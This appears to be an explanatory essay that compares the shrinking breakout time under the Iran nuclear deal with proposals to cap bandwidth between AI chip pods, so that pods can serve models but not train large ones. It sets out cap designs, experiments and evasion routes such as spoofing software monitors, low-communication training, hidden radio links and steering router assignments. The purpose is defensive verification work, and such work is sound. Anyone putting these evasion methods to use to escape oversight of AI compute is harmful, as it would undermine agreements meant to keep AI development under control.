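UN sanctions returned in September 2025. The deal included a procedure called snapback that let any participant bring them back by reporting a serious breach. Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia or China could not block this with a veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started snapback on 28 August, less than two months before it would have expired. Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as invalid.

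Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The fighting damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes draft terms under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides missed the 17 August deadline for negotiating a final agreement.

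Iran and the United States were still divided over Iran's enriched uranium in late November, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief has ruled out sending it abroad. President Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and he moved Vice President Vance, who had helped negotiate the June memorandum, to domestic issues. Iran's foreign minister said in early December that diplomacy was still possible if the United States met Iran's seven demands or took steps to build confidence, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

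Inspections have not resumed at the bombed sites either. The IAEA's only inspections in the quarter before its November board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports the agency's concern about regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran probably keeps its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The traffic is more worrying because Iran has not declared the location of its Isfahan enrichment plant and could be moving uranium there.

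### Why a new deal would buy less time

In May 2026 Strategic Simplicity estimated what a much stricter deal could achieve. It used the same simple model as for the 2015 deal, in which Iran adds cascades every month while it makes enough uranium enriched to 3.67 percent to supply one bomb after further enrichment.

The new model changes two assumptions. It uses an installation rate of six cascades a month instead of two, because the IAEA saw Iran installing them at that rate in 2025. It also uses six units of separative work a year per centrifuge instead of about one, based on how much 60 percent uranium Iran's IR-6s produced.

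| What the deal leaves Iran | New cascades per month | SWU per new machine per year | Time to make the 3.67% uranium | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 limits, with the abilities assumed for 2015 | 2 | 1 | 7 months | about a year |
| 2015 limits, with present abilities | 6 | 6 | just over 3 months | 4 to 5 months |
| No centrifuges and no stock, with present abilities | 6 | 6 | about 5 months | 6 to 7 months |

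With about 170 machines in each cascade, Iran would add roughly 6,000 SWU of annual capacity every month, more than the total capacity it could run under the 2015 deal. Starting with no centrifuges, it would produce no enriched uranium in the first month, about 110 kilograms in the second and more than 400 in the fifth. Negotiators could not offset this growth by demanding a lower limit on centrifuges, because these figures already assume Iran starts with none.

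The better machines save more time than the faster installation. By the same arithmetic, Iran would need about 11 months to make the 3.67 percent uranium if it installed six cascades of old IR-1s a month, and about eight months if it installed two cascades of modern machines a month.

The post calls its calculations "cartoonish" and gives the largest uncertainty as whether Iran has the centrifuges to install. Iran may have kept up the 2025 rate partly by using machines it had already stockpiled. Strikes have since damaged its factories, and it might run short of raw materials. If Iran has lost its spare machines and can make fewer than six cascades a month, breakout would take longer. Some of the simplifications instead make breakout look slower than it would be. For example, the model counts new centrifuges only from the month after Iran installs them, which slightly overstates the time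 needed.

The more hopeful assumptions seem unsafe to rely on, because the IAEA has been largely unable to monitor centrifuge production since 2021. A new deal could reduce the uncertainty by requiring Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges and let inspectors back into the factories. These measures might add more time than further cutting the number of installed machines, which is already zero in the strictest version.

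The estimate also assumes that Iran gives up all its enriched uranium, and diluting the stock to 3.67 percent would not be enough. Mixing 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium with natural uranium to reach that level would produce nearly 9,000 kilograms, almost nine times the feed needed for a bomb in this model. Iran could then skip the first stage and, at the assumed rate of installation, complete the second in about two and a half months, not counting any delay in arranging the cascades. The process would take the full six to seven months only if Iran exported the uranium or diluted it back to its natural level.

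### Political and technical failures

The limits ended because governments chose to abandon them. The United States left the deal a year before Iran announced its first reduction in compliance, and Iran then broke most of the limits openly. Its spokesman presented enrichment to 20 percent as part of a plan to get sanctions lifted. Negotiators had designed the deal to guard against a rush to build a bomb, but Iran took nearly two years to go from its first breaches to 60 percent enrichment. Other governments had plenty of warning, but they neither restored the deal nor stopped the enrichment by other means before Israel attacked Iran in 2025.

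The deal's main penalty, renewed sanctions, had also lost much of its force. The threat gave Iran a reason to comply only while compliance brought relief, and the United States had restored its own sanctions in 2018. When UN sanctions returned, Iran had been exceeding the main enrichment limits for six years.

Some of the technical provisions were themselves weak. Iran could raise its enrichment level in days, using centrifuges it already had. The recording equipment depended on Iran's permission and on regular visits, so the IAEA lost its record of centrifuge production when cooperation broke down. The deal also allowed Iran to test advanced centrifuges, and no later agreement can remove what its engineers learned. Some of the breakout time would have been lost anyway, because the deal would have let Iran expand enrichment from January 2026, though inspectors could have monitored the expansion.

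The redesign of the Arak reactor was the most durable change, and Iran did not reverse it. But Iran had little reason to pursue plutonium while its enrichment programme was advancing quickly.

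## How can hardware be capped so that it serves models but cannot train large ones?

Iran needed only days to raise its enrichment level, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make much more highly enriched uranium. AI chips can likewise both serve and train models, so proposals for capping them limit how fast data can pass between groups of chips, called pods. Pods training a large model together normally exchange updates as large as the model itself every few seconds, while a pod serving a finished model needs to pass only text. A cap between these two levels would allow serving but slow training. Published proposals range from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit per second for each pod, and the 1 gigabit cap depends on further limits on memory, storage and routing.

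### Why training needs so much more traffic

Each pod in a training run usually holds its own copy of the model and trains it on different text from the other pods. The pods average their gradients after every step and apply the same average to every copy. Otherwise, the copies would become separate models, each trained on a small part of the data. Copies that serve users don't need to exchange gradients, because their weights stay fixed.

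Scher and Thiergart calculate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024 along with details of its training. The model has about 405 billion weights. If each weight's entry in the gradient takes two bytes, a pod has to send about 812 gigabytes (GB) at every step and receive as much in return. A step lasted about 6.2 seconds, in which the whole cluster processed 16 million tokens. The traffic in each direction is therefore:

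812 GB / 6.2 seconds = 131 GB per second

For serving, they start from Meta's figure of about 5,000 input tokens a second on 16 chips. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 would read 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to give each one its own number. Since a byte is eight bits, the incoming traffic is:

40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes, or 85 kilobytes (KB), per second

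Outgoing text needs only about 17 KB per second, because the model writes more slowly than it reads. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as serving.

The weakest assumption is that 128 chips serve at the same rate per chip as 16, since larger pods are usually more efficient. A newer estimate gives a smaller gap between serving and training, mainly because newer chips and models process far more tokens. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) considers DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and assumes a pod of 72 chips, each handling up to 10,000 tokens a second. Serving then takes about 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second, while training still takes over 100 GB per second, a ratio of about 100,000.

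### How the 1 Mb/s cap was derived

Setting the cap just below 131 GB per second would achieve little, because developers can train with much less traffic. Each pod can take many steps on its own before the pods merge their results, and it can compress what it sends. Scher and Thiergart suppose that a violator merges results 100 times less often and sends 100 times less data each time:

8.12 GB / 620 seconds = 13.1 MB per second

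They want even this economical run to take about 100 times longer, so the cap has to be about 100 times lower, at 131 KB per second. They round this to 125 KB per second, or 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which still leaves room for the 85 KB of text.

Scher and Thiergart present the figure as an illustration and call the allowance for economical training a large source of error. The cap also leaves little room for faster serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a threshold of 1 to 10 Mb/s, but their DeepSeek example needs about 11 Mb/s. Compressing the text would probably bring it under the limit. Even so, the parties to an agreement would have to revise any fixed number in it as chips improved.

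A violator could also split the model between pods instead of copying it. The first pod would hold the first few layers and pass its intermediate results, called activations, to the pod holding the next layers. This method, pipeline parallelism, avoids merging a full gradient between those pods, but the activations are bulky too. In Llama, each token becomes a list of 16,384 numbers between layers. At two bytes per number, the list takes about 33 KB, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. Training also sends a similar list back.

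### How large a pod can be

The cap restricts only traffic that leaves the pod, so the pod has to be too small for a large training run. It also has to be large enough to hold the model, and a server with eight H100 chips is too small for Llama at two bytes per weight. Scher and Thiergart choose pods of 128 chips partly because most of Llama's training used groups of that size to hold each copy of the model, and partly because a larger pod serves models more efficiently.

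Existing hardware has a similar natural size. The fastest links use copper, which works only over short distances, so *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit for a pod at one rack, about 72 to 144 chips. Optical links could extend a pod beyond 1,152 chips, and Google already builds pods of more than 9,000. Cankaya, in *Research Note*, points out that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one such pod with no traffic crossing its boundary, so a bandwidth cap would not affect it. An agreement would therefore need a maximum pod size, preferably measured in computing power, because a fixed number of chips can do more with each new generation.

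Operators would probably press for larger pods, because serving sends little traffic across a pod's boundary but much more within it. According to a draft circulated at the IETF, an internet standards body, serving has become a dominant user of network capacity inside data centres. One reason is that operators often split the work between groups of machines. Cankaya describes DeepSeek's arrangement, in which units of four servers read the users' input and units of 18 servers write the answers. The reading unit has to send the writing unit its cache, the stored results of reading a conversation, which is far larger than the text. At eight chips per server, the two units together have 176 chips, so DeepSeek would have to rearrange this system to fit it into pods of 128.

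### Caps in chips and in network equipment

A manufacturer could build the cap into the chip. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed this in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that each chip would communicate quickly with a preauthorised group of chips and slowly with everything else. The H100 chip already has fast links within a group, but it does not enforce a speed limit on communication outside the group.

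Ansari also mentions a proposal, which arose from a request for comment by the US export-control bureau, to limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 GB per second. If that limit applied to each chip, it would be far too loose for the Llama example, because a pod of 128 chips could send almost 128 GB per second, nearly as much as ordinary training needs.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, describe how a fixed set could form after the chips are sold. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that controlled its traffic. By default, the chip could exchange data with others only slowly. An owner who wanted a cluster would name its members, and the secure processors would allow fast traffic within the group only after checking that they all had the same list and that their combined computing power was below a threshold. Trying to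 open the enclosure would permanently disable the chip. The processors could allow fast backups encrypted so that only the same cluster could read them. They could also lift the cap for work that a regulator had approved, such as serving a model known to be safe.

A cap built into a chip would remain in force wherever the owner moved the chip, so inspectors would not need to watch every cable. But Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors and enclosures to existing chips would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and replacing most of the old ones would take two to five. Ansari rates caps built into chips as speculative and external limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term.

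Manufacturers could also leave out functions that training needs. Some chips designed for serving models already lack the operations for calculating gradients. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would stop a capable state from training, since it could run the missing operations on other chips or approximate them. They think it might work better for domestic rules, because companies are generally less able than states to evade limits and more likely to obey the law.

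For an international agreement in the near term, Scher and Thiergart favour putting the cap in network equipment, which would work with chips that operators already have. Each pod would connect to the rest of the data centre through a device with a physical switch, set to either 1 Mb/s or a normal speed such as 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Inspectors could see the setting on a camera. Scher and Thiergart expect this equipment to take less than two years to develop, and operators could unplug the fast cables in the meantime. If governments later approved a large training run, the operator could switch the fast links back on, but a government could also use the switch to abandon the cap quickly.

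Software limits take the least work to install. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install a basic traffic monitor and limiter in a couple of person-weeks. But they call this version "trivially spoofable", because it runs on the operator's own machines and the operator controls what it reports. A company could use it to build confidence in its own country, but rival governments could not rely on it.

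### Why Lucid Computing's cap is a thousand times looser

Lucid Computing's 2026 design brief, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, combines other restrictions with a cap on the rate at which data enters and leaves a pod, which is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. A traffic shaper, which holds data to a set rate, would limit the rack to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. This is 1,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

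Both proposals start from the traffic needed to serve models, and almost all of the difference between their caps comes from how they estimate that traffic. The last column shows how much each assumption adds to Lucid Computing's cap.

| Assumption | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 times |
| Bytes per token of text | 2.1 | 4 | 2 times |
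| Formatting, encryption and retries | no allowance | 3 times the text | 3 times |
| Images in the input | no allowance | up to 60 MB per second in total | 11 times |
| Room above the estimated traffic | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Resulting cap | 125 KB per second | 125 MB per second | 1,000 times |

Some of this traffic is avoidable. In one common format for streaming answers, which Cankaya gives as an example, labels and punctuation bring each token to about 250 bytes. A pod of 256 chips generating 385,000 tokens a second would then send 0.77 Gb/s, nearly all of it formatting. If a server outside the pod added the formatting, the pod would need to send less than 1 MB/s. Images would be harder to trim, so a tighter cap might mean serving them from separate pods.

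The looser cap would not stop the low-bandwidth training run in the Llama example, which needs 13.1 MB per second for each pod when Lucid Computing allows 125. The brief aims to prevent a larger run, one that trains a model with ten times as many weights as the largest model the pods serve. Its estimates exclude models small enough to train in one pod, but it says that the cap and router would still prevent pods from training such a model together efficiently. The Llama figures make this doubtful, because each pod would hold a full copy of the model and need the same averaged update, so random routing would do little to hinder the exchange.

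For larger models, Lucid Computing relies heavily on memory. Each pod has 13.5 terabytes (TB) of fast memory. A model with 6 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 6 TB and leaves the rest for users' conversations. Training takes much more memory than serving because the chips must also store gradients and running averages that help set the size of each adjustment to the weights. Even with a memory-efficient method that needs eight bytes per weight, training a model with 60 trillion weights would take 480 TB, the fast memory of 36 pods. The developer would have to split the model between them, and each token's activations would cross the 35 boundaries between pods once in each direction. At about 33 KB per crossing, each token of training text would require roughly 2.3 MB of traffic between pods.

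Random routing makes those crossings less efficient. Pods could not contact one another directly, and a router would send each incoming request to a pod chosen at random from at least 100. Suppose a pod holding the fifth part of the model has activations for a pod holding the sixth. If the 36 parts are spread evenly, only about one delivery in 36 reaches a pod that can use them. Failed deliveries also use up the capped bandwidth of the pods that receive them. Storing every part in every pod would avoid the problem, but the pods do not have enough memory.

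An operator who could choose which pods sat behind each router could get around this by putting the same part of the model on every pod in a group, so that every delivery reached a suitable pod. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, a violator would need 30 to 70 hours per pod to move that pod's share of the model through the capped link. Extra storage would also help a violator, because each pod could then hold more parts, so the operator would have to declare the storage in every pod and keep it within a limit.

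These restrictions depend on one another, much as the Iran deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks did, though Lucid Computing does not make that comparison. The cap alone permits some useful training, and the memory limit achieves little if pods can exchange data quickly. Lucid Computing is working on a prototype but has not yet built the system or tested it against attack.

### What operators would give up

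A model's weights take up about as much space as its gradient, so a tight bandwidth cap slows loading models as well as training them. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama would take about 75 days. At 1 Gb/s, loading a 6 TB model would take about 13 hours. Operators are used to much higher speeds. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia system in which each eight-chip server has a storage link of up to 400 Gb/s, which could deliver all of Llama in about 16 seconds.

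Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast traffic occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But if the fast link works in both directions, pods could use that time to exchange training updates. A full Llama gradient would take about 16 seconds to send at 400 Gb/s. Petrie and colleagues would instead average the cap over several days, so that an operator could load data in a burst and then use little bandwidth. This could work at 1 Gb/s, which allows almost 11 TB a day, but not at 1 Mb/s, which allows only 11 GB.

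Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest the safer solution of loading models through a server that the inspectors trust. The server would hold the weights until someone confirmed that the agreement allowed them, then send them to the pod. Loading needs fast traffic only into the pod, so the outgoing link could stay slow throughout. This would prevent pods from using the loading period to send out their own updates.

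Images and video can exceed the tightest caps. Scher and Thiergart consider letting pods receive images but return only text, or serving other media from pods with extra oversight. They acknowledge that blocking image generation would be costly. In a small test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second, below their limit of 1 MB per second but more than five times the 1 Mb/s cap. Video needed less bandwidth because each clip took so long to compute. A text-only rule would cause a serious commercial loss, which is a good reason to prefer a somewhat looser cap with other safeguards.

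Lucid Computing's design would also change how AI agents work. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out a task. No tool could run inside the pod, so the model would write out a request, software outside the pod would carry it out, and the result would return through the random router as a new question. Lucid Computing expects most serving systems to need modest re-engineering for this change, which it regards as the heaviest burden on developers.

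Random routing takes extra computing time because the next request in a conversation will usually reach a different pod, which must process the whole conversation from the beginning. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. A single pod that kept its earlier results would process 100,000 tokens in total. If each request went to a new pod, the total would be about 2.5 million. This repetition does not break the cap, which already allows for pods processing input as fast as they can. Lucid Computing says the effect on performance needs more research. It suggests letting an overloaded pod stop taking new requests for about ten seconds, with limits so that a violator could not use these pauses to steer traffic.

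Researchers would lose more flexibility than companies that only serve models. Under Lucid Computing's rules, they could not adjust a model's weights inside a pod, and would find it harder to install new software, investigate faults interactively or connect directly to a database. They would need separate machines for that work, with their own oversight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that much AI computing consists of experiments rather than final training runs, and that they did not test such experiments or non-AI uses such as weather simulation. An agreement that capped every chip could therefore obstruct much permitted science. Governments could leave some chips uncapped for research, but would then have to limit how many chips they exempted.

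The equipment itself should be cheap. Cankaya estimates that devices that record traffic at the edge of a data centre, which are similar to those a cap would need, would cost about $5,900 each, including optical connections. A data centre with 200,000 chips would need about 2,800 of them if every 72-chip pod had its own, for a total of about $16 million. That is less than 0.2 percent of the $9.3 billion that Cankaya cites as the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

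### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to confirm that a pod's only outside connection is the capped one. Data centres usually have several networks. *DualPath* describes a system in which each chip has its own 400 Gb/s link to chips in other servers, and each server has a separate link to storage. Cankaya adds the management networks that staff use to administer the machines, and notes that some data centres keep all these networks separate while others run several through the same switches. If inspectors capped only the links between chips, pods could exchange gradients by writing them to shared storage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the management networks, which their prototype did not.

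The cables also need checking. Ordinary Ethernet cables carry at least 1 Gb/s, so the 1 Mb/s cap needs special equipment. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to monitor the supply of approved cables in case someone substitutes a faster one that looks the same. After that, cameras and unannounced visits would show whether anyone had changed the wiring or moved a switch.

Hidden radio links are harder to spot. Researchers have trained small models over connections of 500 Mb/s, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the speed of a 5G phone, so a concealed transmitter might be enough to connect a pod to a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing would also have inspectors open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Inspectors could count the storage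 drives at the same time.

The inspecting government and the operator would also both have to trust the device that enforces the cap. The government might suspect that the operator's device let extra traffic through, and the operator might suspect the government's device of spying. Lucid Computing suggests connecting two devices in series, one made by each side, so that all traffic passes through both and either can enforce the limit. The devices would measure only how much data passed, so the operator could encrypt the contents.

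## How well do capped links separate serving from training?

Capped links separate serving from the usual training methods very well. In a July 2026 experiment, training sent at least 200,000 times as much data between machines as serving text did. The gap is narrower for methods designed to train over slow links, which have so far produced only models far smaller than the leading ones. A cap of 1 Mb/s on each pod would probably still slow such training more than a hundredfold. A 1 Gb/s cap would do little without further limits on memory and routing. US export rules restricted chip links for a year, but so loosely that the chips remained useful for training.

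### The 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips (released in 2020), over a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Each server represented a pod, and the link represented the connection that a cap would restrict. A program on each server measured the traffic and raised an alarm if it stayed above 1 MB/s, eight times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested.

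The experiments included two ordinary training jobs, both of which adjusted an existing model. One used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the other used a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion weights that activates only some of them for each token. Both jobs split the model across the two nodes, so the nodes had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. For comparison, the nodes also served text, images and five-second video clips.

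| Workload | Model | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB per second |
| Serving images | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks near 700 KB per second |
| Serving text | Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB per second |

The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so these rates are averages that smooth out much shorter bursts. Video produced less traffic than images.

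The low-communication job tested whether a violator could stay below the alarm. Each of the two nodes trained its own copy of the model for 500 steps before they exchanged results. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the alarm still caught the job because each exchange produced a burst at least 150 times the alarm level.

Unlike an alarm, which only tells inspectors about a violation, a hard cap slows the violation down. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They give no timings, but their traffic totals allow a rough estimate. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary job would have moved its 10 TB in about an hour and a half. The table shows how long the same data would take over a capped link.

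| Hard cap | Ordinary training (10 TB) | Low-communication training (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 1 Mb per second | 2.5 years | 9 days |

The looser cap would make low-communication training take only about 20 times as long as the original hour and a half. The tighter cap would make it take about 160 times as long, more than the hundredfold delay Scher and Thiergart wanted. The alarm therefore looked more effective than a hard cap at the same level would have.

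The experiment also understated the traffic that serving would create in a commercial data centre, because the nodes handled only about one request every two seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB of text per second for a busy pod of 72 modern chips, 140 times what they measured. Images leave even less room below the alarm level. Two old chips came close to it at the experiment's slow pace, so a full pod serving images would almost certainly exceed it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that each cluster's limit should reflect the work it does. That is sensible, but it would give operators a reason to exaggerate how much traffic their customers need.

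The experiment also used only four chips. Commercial systems spread one model over dozens of chips and divide the work in several ways at once, while the models in the experiment fitted on one or two. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left out common ways of speeding up serving, such as storing the results of earlier parts of a conversation. They also did not test training methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights, which need less traffic. Their results confirm that the gap exists on real hardware but don't show how wide it is in the systems an agreement would cover.

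### From software to hardware

Because the monitor was software on the operator's own machines, even an average developer could easily hide a violation from it. A separate device would be harder to tamper with if inspectors controlled it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that limits traffic at each tray, one of the removable units that make up a rack of chips. It uses data processing units, which are programmable network processors that work separately from a server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success, but one prototype is weak evidence that such a device would withstand a determined government.

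Amodo Design has published more about a device that records traffic instead of limiting it. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of equipment that calculates a short fingerprint of every data packet. Inspectors could later use the fingerprints to check an operator's account of what passed through a link. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with a 400 Gb/s link when the packets were ordinary-sized or larger. A data processing unit reached only about 162 Gb/s, even with its built-in encryption hardware.

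A cap would make this recording much easier. A link limited to 1 Gb/s carries a four-hundredth of the data, well within what the smaller device handled. Inspectors could therefore start with a cap and add fingerprinting later without putting a large server on every link.

Software can also try to recognise training by combining signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. A hard cap has an advantage because it slows any job that needs a lot of traffic, even if nobody recognises the job as training.

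### Training over slow links

Low-communication training, in which groups of chips merge their results less often and compress what they send, is the main technical threat to bandwidth caps. Developers have legitimate reasons to want it, since it lets them combine chips at several sites when no single site has enough electricity, and newer versions keep running when some hardware fails. Google and other large laboratories are working on it, so the methods will probably improve even if no one wants to evade a cap.

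The savings make training less efficient. Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of what each has learned. Compression also makes the updates slightly inaccurate. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated these losses for training runs spread over many small sites. Drift between the copies caused the largest loss in most runs, and that loss grew with the number of copies but was smaller for larger models.

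The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. The chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing instead of waiting for data, and the developers compressed the updates 146-fold with little loss of quality. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, despite being trained on considerably less text. The run was still small by current standards, at about 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or roughly 1 percent of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of today's leading models.

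Rahman's simulation suggests that these methods could support much larger training runs. It covers sites that each have the computing power of up to 16 H100 chips and are connected by ordinary internet lines. At 100 Mb/s per site, a run of 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times the size of the Covenant run, would cost about three times as much as it would in a single data centre. The simulation relies on a long extrapolation. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion weights, but some of the simulated runs use up to 250 times as many copies.

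Rahman considers bandwidth caps unlikely to work against secret sites on the public internet. A government could not audit every broadband customer, and a fast connection costs little compared with the chips. Inspectors of a declared data centre are in a much stronger position because they know where the chips are and can examine the cables.

For declared sites, Rahman's simulation supports a tight cap. Reducing the connection from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s slightly more than doubled the cost of the cheapest hardware for the 10²⁵-operation run, to $31 million. Reducing it further to 10 Mb/s raised the cost to $2.8 billion, a 90-fold increase. A cap may therefore have little effect until it is low enough to make communication the main constraint.

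The proposed pod caps lie on opposite sides of that level. Dividing each pod's bandwidth by its computing power helps to compare the caps, since a faster pod completes more training between exchanges.

| Case | Bandwidth per H100's worth of computing |
|---|---|
| Lucid Computing's cap | 6 Mb/s |
| Rahman's sites at 100 Mb/s | 6 Mb/s |
| Rahman's sites at 10 Mb/s | 0.6 Mb/s |
| Scher and Thiergart's cap | 0.008 Mb/s |

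None of these works compares the proposed caps with the connection speeds in Rahman's simulation. The comparison implies that Lucid Computing's cap, taken alone, would leave pods about as well connected as sites that Rahman found could train together at a modest extra cost. Scher and Thiergart's cap is about one-eightieth of the bandwidth of the slowest connection in the simulation.

A calculation for a larger model gives a similar result. Suppose each pod can hold a model with a trillion weights and trains it for five minutes between exchanges. An update with four bytes for each weight would be 4 TB, or about 27 GB if the developers could compress it as much as Covenant's. A pod would need two and a half days to send that at 1 Mb/s, so training would take more than 700 times as long. At 10 Mb/s, sending the update would take six hours, and training would take about 70 times as long. At 1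 Gb/s, it would take less than four minutes to send, and the pod could send one update while computing the next.

Developers could lengthen the time between exchanges to reduce the delay, but the copies would then drift further apart. No one knows how much drift a very large model could tolerate, because the largest published run trained a model less than a tenth of this size. Anyone setting a cap should therefore leave a wide margin and revise the limit as the methods improve.

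### The 350-fold estimate

Lucid Computing combines its 1 Gb/s cap with limited memory and a random router. It estimates that with all three, training a model with ten times as many weights as the one the pods serve would take at least 350 times as many chips as usual, or 350 times as long.

The estimate starts from a model with 60 trillion weights. With ordinary links, each pod taking part would process 12,000 training tokens a second, if its chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Lucid Computing then makes several assumptions in the violator's favour. It lets the pods use slower memory as well as their fastest, so that 16 pods can hold the model instead of 36. Each token then crosses between pods 30 times, counting both directions. Lucid Computing also assumes that the violator can compress each crossing fourfold, to 8 KB, and that one random delivery in 16 reaches a pod that can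 use it:

30 crossings × 8 KB = 240 KB per token

240 KB × 16 deliveries = 3.84 MB per token

125 MB per second / 3.84 MB = 32.6 tokens per second

12,000 / 32.6 = about 370

The calculation also assumes that the violator has perfect scheduling, no hardware failures and free use of computers outside the pods. Without the compression, the slowdown would be about 1,500-fold. If the pods could also use only their fastest memory, it would be nearly 8,000-fold.

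At a 370-fold slowdown, a training run that normally takes 69 million chip-hours would take about 26 billion. Even a secret fleet of 720,000 chips would need about four years. Lucid Computing values the chip time at $50 billion to $100 billion, which would be hard for any government to spend without a rival noticing.

The slowdown depends heavily on the design staying intact. It is inversely proportional to the cap, so raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would reduce it to about 37 times. It would fall to about 25 times if the operator could choose which pods shared a router. If two techniques that nobody has demonstrated at this scale both worked, the slowdown would be about 140 times.

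The slowdown also depends on how large a model the violator wants. Lucid Computing notes that it shrinks as the new model gets closer in size to the one the pods serve, but gives no figure for a smaller target. Its formula implies a slowdown of roughly 70 times for a model twice as large, if the model's other proportions stay the same. A violator might prefer to train several such models in succession, since each would be slowed far less than a model ten times as large. A government worried about this kind of steady progress should therefore ask for the slowdown at several model sizes.

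Lucid Computing has not tested the estimate. Most of the analysis is in an appendix that it generated with Anthropic's Claude, and part of that appendix is out of date. It lists the largest public low-communication runs as training models of about 10 billion weights, but Covenant-72B is seven times larger. This does not affect the 350-fold figure, because the calculation already treats exchanges between separate copies of the model as free. The arithmetic is easy to check and follows from the stated assumptions. It is less certain that a real data centre would meet them, particularly the assumption that pods connect only through the router. Lucid Computing leaves a full analysis of physical security for later.

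### The A800 and H800

The United States has already restricted the speed of chip links, though its purpose was to limit China's access to advanced computing. An October 2022 rule restricted exports of chips that both exceeded a set level of computing performance and could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. The links on Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly that speed. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links while keeping the computing performance. It made the A800 for the Chinese market with links of 400 GB per second, then the H800, a version of the H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 GB per second.

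DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months and released it in December 2024. Rahman gives the training total as 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly seven times that of the Covenant run. The slower links made extra work for DeepSeek's engineers, who limited how many servers each token's data could be sent to and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. But they still trained one of the strongest open models of its time.

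This is a natural experiment in capping links, although it had no control group, since DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s. The result is what one would expect from the traffic figures, because the H800's fast links kept almost half their speed and the rule did not stop buyers from connecting servers at 400 Gb/s per chip.

A pod cap would restrict those connections between servers instead. A group of 128 H800s, at 400 Gb/s each, can send 6.4 TB per second to other servers. Scher and Thiergart would allow a pod of that size 125 KB per second, about 50 million times less. Lucid Computing's cap for its 72-chip pods is about 29,000 times lower than what the same network would provide. DeepSeek's success shows that the 2022 threshold was too high to prevent training, but it is weak evidence about caps so much lower.

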